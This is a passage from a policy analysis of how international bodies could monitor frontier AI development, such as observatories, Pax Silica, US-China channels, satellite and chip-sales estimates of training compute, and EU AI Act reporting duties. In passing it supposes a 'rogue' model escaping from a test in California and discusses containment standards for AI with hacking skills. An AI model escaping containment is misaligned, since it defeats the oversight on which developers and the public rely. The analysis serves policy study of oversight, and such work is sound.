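Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* reports that the EU had still not signed on 16 November, and describes the declaration as a non-binding political text with no money attached. Helberg told the Financial Times that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign the following week. On 1 December, the South Korean broadcaster SBS's story about a Helberg briefing, *헬버그 미 국무차관 "'팍스 실리카'는 미래 결정할 자유 위한 것"*, still gave the number of countries as ten. The figure may only describe the ceremony, so it is weak evidence that the EU had stayed out. The ten governments resolved to set up the working groups "among us", so a government that never signs may not get a seat. If the Netherlands and the EU never sign, the security group may therefore lack both ASML's home government and the European AI Office.

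### An observatory and a panel

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues propose a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, but one that works much faster. The observatory's members would be governments, scientific bodies and universities, and they would nominate the contributors.

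The proposed observatory would have six tasks. It would keep a standard global database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems. It would pool basic facts about AI spending, locations and uses, which are scattered across many sources. Working groups would study the effects of AI on jobs, education, media and health care. Governments could ask it for policy options and model laws. It would also publish an annual report, with forecasts mostly about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

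The registry is the task that comes closest to monitoring developers, but its selection criteria favor widely used systems. Mulgan and colleagues would select systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend interacting with them and the stakes. A model that a developer uses only inside the company scores close to zero on the first two, so the registry would probably list a popular chatbot long before an unreleased model that can break into computer networks. A training run would not appear at all, because there is no system yet.

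Two other ideas in the proposal would reach further into companies. The observatory would ideally set rules for access to models, although it would have no power to enforce them. It could also introduce whistleblowing methods similar to the American government's rewards for employees who report harmful or illegal acts. The proposal gives this second idea only one sentence, but it is probably the more valuable, because an engineer can report an undeclared training run, which a satellite image cannot reveal. However, that engineer would need legal protection at home, which only a national government can give.

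Parts of this now exist. The OECD and MIT keep incident databases, and the UN Scientific Panel, which released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, does roughly the job of the observatory's annual report. Because the General Assembly created it, the Panel has the legitimacy that Mulgan and colleagues wanted, but it does not run a registry.

### The calls of September and October 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 (summarised in Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks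 UN member states to consider founding an institution that would write common standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together whenever a model passed an agreed capability threshold.

An institution that enables verification might send its own inspectors or only supply methods for states to use on each other. These options would differ greatly in cost and in what the institution could learn. The leaders have not defined the thresholds either. Even if they had, only a model's developer and testers would know that it had crossed one, and somebody would have to announce it. Without a duty to report, governments would meet when a company prompted them to, or after something had gone wrong in public.

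The 22 signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa, a leader from the UAE, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Most of the signatories are therefore asking for access to companies in other countries, which is easier to support than opening up their own. EU ministers were in the same position on 1 December, when several of them called for stronger international cooperation on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

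The October letter is narrower. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They wanted the registry to become public eventually, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the Azerbaijani agency Report's version of a Reuters story. They also wanted developers to isolate new frontier models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which had no formal enforcement mechanism. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

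Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, so his signature suggests he doesn't think a panel that assesses evidence is enough. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue systems. That may be true for the EU market, but Europeans would learn little through the Act about a model that escaped from a test in California and had never been on sale in Europe.

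The narrow mandate is a strength because a registry can collect reports of serious breaches without permission to enter a laboratory. A company that has had a serious breach usually has to tell somebody, if only the victim, who can report it too. However, the registry will contain no information about models that have behaved well.

### Who would learn of a large training run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers report, and evaluators test, potentially dangerous training runs larger than any yet carried out. It put the largest so far at 10^26 FLOP, a convenient size for a test case. About 29,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would need 100 days to finish such a run. The test is whether any of the seven arrangements would learn of it.

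In the United States, the federal government has the best chance of learning about the training run. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, so officials would probably hear of the run only when the developer brought them the finished model, months after training began. Members of a wider TTC or of Pax Silica would know only what American officials decided to tell them. The UN Panel could cite only an outside estimate, as could an observatory unless a whistleblower came forward. The scientists' registry would record nothing unless the model later caused an incident. The Norwegian-Finnish institution could ask about the run only if the United States joined it and accepted a duty to answer.

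Pax Silica has no Chinese member to ask about AI development in China. Its members could look for gaps in chip exports, but those records do not cover chips that Chinese companies make themselves. Their intelligence services might know more but would be slow to share it with 25 governments. A UN body could ask Chinese officials and scientists, and Beijing might declare a training run, but nobody at the UN could check the declaration. The US-China channel concerns incidents, so Washington might learn about a Chinese model that had gone badly wrong but would not learn about other Chinese models this way.

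The case for the club is strongest for a site in the UAE or Qatar. Both belong to Pax Silica, as does the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The exporting government can find out how many chips went into the site, and the host government knows how much electricity it draws, so together they could work out the most computation it could have done. Saudi Arabia is not on The National's June list of members, so for a Saudi site the club would have only the chip count.

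They still wouldn't know who the customer was. A data centre in Abu Dhabi might be working for an American developer, a local one or a Chinese company that rents the machines over the internet. The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on 16 November to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in this way, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. The American government evidently didn't think a partner's promise could replace a licence, and licences also create records.

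As they stand, none of the arrangements would reliably reveal a 10^26 FLOP run in progress in any of the three places. Pax Silica would come closest in the UAE or Qatar, but even there its members would know the size of the site and little about what was being run on it.

### A small club or every state

The choice of members is usually described as a trade-off, in which a small club containing the leading developers would know more than a universal body but have less legitimacy. By the UN Panel's count, the United States has 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China has 15%. Pax Silica includes the United States but not China, so it covers between 75% and 85%. A UN body that Washington ignored would cover at most 25%. A club has to include both countries to contain the leading developers, and those two alone would cover 90% of the computing power and 94 of the 107 notable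 models the Panel counted for 2025.

That club almost exists. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, described a planned emergency mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, and officials were relying on direct contact between senior people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely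 after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

Even a working channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out everyone else. A hospital in Kenya or a software company in France could be harmed by a breach that the two governments knew about but had not announced.

How many members a monitoring body should have depends on who holds the information it needs. Developers in two countries hold nearly all the useful information about large training runs, so adding other countries to a body that monitors those runs adds legitimacy but no information. Incidents affect people in many countries, and the victims hold part of the evidence, so an incident registry with more members will receive more reports. It will be hard to choose members for a body that does both jobs, and two bodies with different members may well be easier to found than one.

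*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes both an agency modelled on the IAEA and a US-led partnership of allies. Some governments are already pursuing both approaches. Finland and Norway launched the call for a UN-linked institution and are members of Pax Silica. Leaders from Australia, Singapore and the UAE endorsed that call, and all three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration eight weeks later.

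### Washington, Beijing and the UN's critics

The US government rejects the universal option. Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, much as his science adviser had told the Security Council in September. The US position has some merit, because a new international authority could slow American companies while China, which might make false declarations, carried on as before.

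One reply is that a monitoring body regulates nobody. The UN Panel cannot stop a training run, and an observatory that counts data centres does not constrain AI. But the people who want an observatory also want regulation to follow, which weakens this reply. Mulgan and colleagues describe theirs as "a necessary condition for more serious regulation of AI in the future", and an American official could fairly quote that against them.

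A better reply starts from what Washington wants. CNA reports that the American side proposed a notification mechanism to Beijing, and Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favour moderate AI rules for safety. The administration evidently wants to know about dangerous events in Chinese laboratories. It will have to offer something similar in return, but a narrow exchange of facts about incidents does not require it to accept anyone else's rules. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress on 3 November may shift American policy on AI, but the president still conducts foreign policy, so a body that needs Washington's cooperation before 2029 should probably ask only for such an exchange.

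Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes a case against European membership. It quotes a Shanghai professor's warning that members could face American constraints on chips and pressure to buy American products. It also cites a report that France has called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe".

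The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not meant to isolate any country. That is hard to reconcile with a declaration in which "aligned partners" guard their technology against "hostile actors". The Chinese complaint describes Pax Silica mostly accurately, but that doesn't mean China would open its laboratories to a body with a wider membership. Xi asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and for AI to stay under human control in Shenzhen in November, but neither request involves letting outsiders in. Every government could endorse the Norwegian-Finnish call, with no ideological test, but China did not. Beijing may have preferred not to join somebody else's initiative, but endorsing the call would have been a way to show support for verification.

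Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the UN works only on the demand side of AI. It publishes ethical guidelines, measures effects on society and tries to steer AI towards development goals. On the supply side, where companies train, evaluate and release frontier models, the UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. The United States and Britain test models before release, and he asked why the other 191 UN members should go without that assurance.

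He proposes a modest remedy. The UN would set up a small standing evaluation unit using assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the laboratories to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to it. He thinks companies would accept because a UN test would give them a credential trusted in markets outside those two countries, and might save them from dealing with regulators country by country. He notes that nuclear inspection also looked politically impossible in 1953, yet the IAEA was founded four years later. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while AI inspections would have to begin with the two leading powers.

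Supporters of the UN could defend its work on the demand side by pointing out that most of its members have AI users but no frontier developers, and have a legitimate interest in how the technology affects them. That is a fair argument for the Panel, but it doesn't answer Accascina's question about the 191.

### Where to put it

The bigger problem for a UN evaluation unit is American export law. In June 2026, The National reported, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign citizen from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, by Accascina's account, the department allowed the release of the company's most capable model to about a hundred American institutions. During those weeks, a Norwegian or Kenyan tester working for the UN could not have used the models, even with Anthropic's agreement. Moving the unit from Geneva to New York would not have helped,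 because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. As worded, it would have barred British government testers too.

A good location is therefore not enough to give an international body access to American models. To test them, the body needs a written exemption for its staff from the US government before it hires anyone. Washington might grant one to an organisation with few members and cleared personnel, but is much less likely to grant one to an organisation with Chinese employees.

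If the State Department housed the body, as it in effect houses Pax Silica, American cooperation would be easier but Chinese cooperation would be close to impossible. An existing organisation such as the OECD, which already keeps a database, could take on the incident registry sooner than a new agency could. Guterres has also advised member states to build on existing mechanisms. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, a drawback it could reduce by accepting reports from anyone.

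The most promising host for monitoring training runs may be a country with large data centres and few frontier developers of its own. The UAE and Singapore fit that description, and both have endorsed the call for verification and the San Francisco Declaration. Either government could require local data centres to declare runs above a threshold, and could invite a small international team to receive the declarations. Neither step would need a treaty or a UN vote. Developers could respond by moving their largest runs elsewhere, and American companies would probably ask Washington to object. A pilot would at least show how many companies reacted in these ways.

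## Observing AI from public data, satellites and chip sales

Until a government requires developers to declare their training runs, a monitoring body has to rely on public information, of which there is a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, runs *Data centers*, a public database covering 99 AI sites whose computers can together draw an estimated 15.7 gigawatts. The group also estimates how many AI chips each designer sells and who owns them. Epoch AI's work is a fair test of what an observatory could achieve, partly because the group publishes its error margins and mistakes.

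### Papers, model releases and test scores

Developers' publications are the easiest source to use. If a company reports how many chips trained a model and for how many days, an analyst can use those numbers to estimate the training compute in FLOP. Leading developers now rarely report these figures. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

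The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that trend continued, somebody carried out a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but outsiders can't tell whether anybody did.

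An observatory can use benchmarks to learn what a released model can do, which it cannot learn from chip data. Errors usually come from the test itself. Epoch AI (2025) examined OSWorld, a benchmark of how well AI operates a computer, and found that it relies on simple tasks and that success often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. A rising score may partly mean that models have become better at guessing what the test's designers wanted. A monitoring body should therefore read a sample of the tasks before it reports a trend, which takes little effort.

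Neither source helps with an unreleased model, and export limits like those on Anthropic's newest models can make even a released one inaccessible.

### Company accounts and chip sales

Companies tell investors things that they would not voluntarily tell a regulator. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from the last figure that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible hourly prices gave a broadly similar estimate.

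Even a candid disclosure can leave out a lot. OpenAI's figure presumably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add about 25%. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because the 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

Analysts estimate the world total from chip designers' figures. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database describes how the group estimates that number. The group uses executives' comments to split the revenue, which was $111.0 billion for the three quarters to October 2025, among chip models. It then divides each share by an estimated price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

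This method gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said six million had been sold outside China, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip. That makes three million chips, so the estimate was about 15% too low. A monitor that took his statement at face value would have overcounted by a factor of two. For the previous generation, the estimate was slightly too high, at 4.3 million against Huang's four million.

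Those are good results, but Huang's numbers are no longer an independent check. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that staff found a bug causing the Nvidia model to use higher prices than intended. The corrected model estimated more older-generation chips than Nvidia had apparently sold, so staff raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. That was sensible, but it made Huang's numbers partly an input to the estimate, so an observatory would need other evidence to verify Nvidia's claims.

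Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates, which matters for any judgement about China.

On these figures, the computing power that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Growth estimates also vary widely with how the same chips are measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in arithmetic operations, and 4.6-fold when measured by the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory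 and on how fast chips exchange data.

Sales figures also overstate the computing power in operation. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were operating by then if buyers take three months to install a chip, and around 12 million if they take six.

Chip sales also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that owns it, and most frontier developers rent. Its Chinese totals leave out smuggled chips, which an observatory could trace only with help from governments. Customs records, which help show where chips go, suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The UN Panel's count of the largest known clusters put 75% in the United States and 15% in China.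 The two methods agree fairly well about the United States and less well about China, where a monitor most needs help.

### Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres relies on this. Staff find sites through company announcements, news or old databases, or by searching satellite images for freshly cleared land. They recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are good enough to follow construction, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better.

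They then estimate what each unit can cool from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products, and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the most power the computers can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The whole facility typically needs 1.2 times as much electricity as its computers at the biggest cloud companies, and 1.4 times as much at others.

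One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. Google's permit allows for 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which works out at just under 212 megawatts. Where the group could only compare the model with another estimate, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Its staff tuned the model on these same reference cases, however, so the agreement somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. According to their broader analysis, which is a better guide to the typical error, an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

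The larger mistakes come from misreading the equipment. When staff mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, and they can house tens of thousands of chips.

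In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address and the owner. Many countries publish no such permits. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Grid data can also miss AI sites. Colossus 2, the data centre that Musk's SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest AI sites in the world. Cleanview, a data vendor, reported that it had no utility power. Gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi supplied it, so an observatory that followed only the local utility's figures would have missed the site.

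Colossus 2 also shows how the sources can be combined. In September 2025 analysts counted 121 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. The company later reported in its stock market filing that its first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power". By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing implied at least 830 megawatts of power for servers. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives the published figure of 946 megawatts. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900.

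The best-known number in this field comes mostly from a company's own declaration, which outsiders then checked against images of equipment. The two agreed to within about 10%, and the check counts as verification even though nobody had a right to enter the site.

The figure also went out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, above Colossus 2, with 1,037 megawatts. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a body that published once a year would usually list the wrong site as the largest.

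The list is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The main gap is sites below about 100 megawatts, which are numerous and attract less news. A new monitoring body could use this data, which anyone may reuse with credit, and spend its own money on the smaller sites and on countries without public permits. It would also have to train its own image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but not detailed instructions for reading the images, and that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its version to companies.

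### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

China is the hardest country to observe from outside because fewer documents are public there. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned sites.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger is one of the largest in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts used small signs in satellite images to judge whether each building was running. A turning fan, for example, leaves coloured smears because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour over the towers of one building, and in May they saw cars parked outside another.

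Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI then worked out the site's power. Four buildings, three of them in operation, have dense cooling with a capacity of 286 megawatts. That figure is plausible, since the substation can deliver 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development zone.

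Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports as its headline finding, by Ben Cottier, that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (81,000 divided by 1,112,000). Horinger has about 18% of Colossus 2's power, and the rest of the difference comes from Huawei's chips, which deliver roughly 40% as much computing per megawatt as Nvidia's. Compared with the larger Colossus 2 of late November, Horinger's share of computing capacity falls to about 5.5%.

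The power estimate is more certain than the estimate of which chips the site contains. The 76% comes from reports about a zone with dozens of data centres, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. If all its racks were in use, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 10% of the August figure for Colossus 2. The mixture of chips matters more. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's sister site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but analysts had concluded that the site contained a different mixture of chips. An error of that size is larger than the factor of 1.4 they give for power, and satellite images would not have revealed it.

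Official Chinese figures are of little help in checking outside estimates. Local authorities put the whole zone's AI computing at 146,000 petaflops, or 1.46 × 10^20 operations per second, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), but Epoch AI puts Huawei's site alone at 1.6 × 10^20. The two may be counting different operations. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 8 or 16 bits, and they usually work twice as fast with 8. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations. If the officials counted 16-bit ones, Huawei's site would account for about 55% of the zone's computing, which is plausible. But the official figure doesn't specify a number format, so nobody can use it to check Epoch AI's estimate. A monitoring body could usefully ask China which format it used.

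### From megawatts to training runs

The formula for the size of a training run starts from the number of chips. A monitor that knows only a site's power can estimate that number first:

compute = IT power ÷ power per chip × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed achieved.

Assuming round figures of 1.5 kilowatts and a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would power about 631,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, also a round figure, the site would perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. It could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, in about five hours, and a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks.

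The chip figures can be refined. SpaceX's filing gives 110,000 chips for 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, including the processors, memory and networking in the servers. With the remaining IT equipment, the whole site comes to about 2.15 kilowatts per chip, which means 440,000 chips. Epoch AI rates each chip at about 2.5 times an H100, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The round figure of 2.5 × 10^15 is the 16-bit speed, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8 bits, so the higher speed is probably right. The two corrections have opposite effects, so the rough answer was not far off.

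There is no good public source for utilisation. The 35% is an assumption, so the table varies it between 20% and 50%. The last two rows also apply the error of 1.4 to the power estimate. That error is probably too large for Colossus 2, where SpaceX reported the chip counts, but about right for a site that analysts can assess only from its cooling.

| Assumptions for Colossus 2 | FLOP per day | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^27 |
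|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures above | 4.8 × 10^25 | 5 hours | 21 days |
| 440,000 chips, 8-bit, 35% | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.6 hours | 15 days |
| 440,000 chips, 16-bit, 35% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 440,000 chips, 8-bit, 20% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6 hours | 26 days |
| 440,000 chips, 8-bit, 50% | 9.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 hours | 11 days |
| Power 1.4 times lower, 16-bit, 20% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 18 hours | 74 days |
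| Power 1.4 times higher, 8-bit, 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |

The highest and lowest estimates differ almost tenfold, but even the lowest has the site passing 10^25 FLOP in less than a day, so a monitor can be confident that a site like this one could easily exceed the EU's threshold. On the middle assumptions, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. Horinger, with 8-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation, would need about two days for 10^25 FLOP and nearly seven months for 10^27. An observatory could therefore say with some confidence that a run of 10^27 FLOP is unlikely at Horinger unless Huawei linked it to other sites.

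A tenfold range is far too wide for other purposes. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP and a developer declared that it had used its entire site for 20 days, the figures in the table could not show whether the declaration was true. Checking it would require the developer's own records of what its chips did.

### Capacity and use

All these calculations assume that one customer uses the whole site for one training run, which is rarely true. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, all use Colossus 2, and outsiders know this because the companies announced the deals. Arrangements at other sites are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who the user is or how much of the site they have. If Anthropic rented a third of Colossus 2, a 10^27 FLOP training run would take 45 days instead of 15 under the middle assumptions.

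Much of the world's computing power is used for things other than developing frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its computing power to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Chips give off heat whatever they are used for, so observers cannot tell from heat alone which ones are being used for frontier AI.

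Some sites are also partly idle. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The Chinese technology company Tencent put the average use of AI chips in Chinese computing centres below 30%, according to ABC Color. That figure probably describes how often the chips are busy, not the share of peak speed they reach while working. Vapour and turning fans show that a building is operating but are a poor guide to how heavily it is being used.

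Local officials told ABC Color that more than 80% of the computing power at Horinger serves Beijing, some 400 kilometres away. This may be true, but satellite images can't confirm it, or show whether the computing power is used for training or for serving customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its computing power, even the American government needs something like a Know Your Customer scheme, in which the law requires sellers to identify their buyers.

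Capacity also becomes a less reliable guide to capability each year, because developers find ways to do more with the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for some of that fall, so it is only a rough measure of progress in algorithms. The range is also too wide for a monitor to convert FLOP into capability reliably, and it covers only models on the market. If a company discovers a much more efficient way to train, its data centres will look the same from outside.

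Internal deployment is just as hard to detect, because it requires no new building or extra cooling and adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue. A company's employees may well be using an unreleased model to develop the next one without any change in the observatory's figures for that company.

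## Getting reports from developers and sharing them across borders

Satellite images and company accounts do not reveal internal deployment, so governments have to ask developers about it. The EU, California and New York now require developers to report some information, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Nobody wrote these rules with an international body in mind. An international body could ask developers directly, but it would often do better to get information that regulators already hold. Confidentiality law limits how much of that information regulators can share across borders.

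The 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sorts the reporting requirements emerging at the time into four groups: advance notice of large training runs, details of physical and cyber security, reports of large data centres and big foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. Neither the EU nor the United States legally requires all four.

### The European notification

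The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, carries systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The count is cumulative, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the long first run and 3 × 10^24 on later training exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52*. Companies book chips for a big run well ahead, so a developer usually knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition, and the Commission could receive the notice before training ends. Of the duties described here, this comes closest to advance notice of a training run.

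The developer may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject this. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if nobody reported it, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

A notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so "more than 10^25" might be enough. xAI's Grok 4 used about fifty times that much, so such a notice would reveal little about a model's actual total. Developers must record that total, along with training time and energy use, in technical documentation that the European AI Office gets only if it asks. Under the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), a request must state its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If documents are not enough,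 the Office may test the model itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

The documentation also allows a crude check of declared computation against declared energy use. At a site like Colossus 2, with 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 35% of peak speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 15 days and use roughly 340 gigawatt-hours for the computers alone. If a developer declared that run and only 100 gigawatt-hours, one of the figures would be wrong, because the same chips would need nearly 120 gigawatt-hours even at full speed. This check catches careless declarations, but a developer that invented both figures could make them agree.

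The Act is weakest on internal deployment. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before then. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, exempts models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe will probably notify the EU early, but one that keeps a model in California to help design the next one, with no plan to sell it, has a good argument that it has no obligations under the Act.

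The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not close this gap. It gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Its main change for frontier developers is that the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Office can order access to these systems, make companies preserve records, enter business premises, copy files and question staff. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. However, the Office can only enter premises in the Union, and most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

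### Compute thresholds

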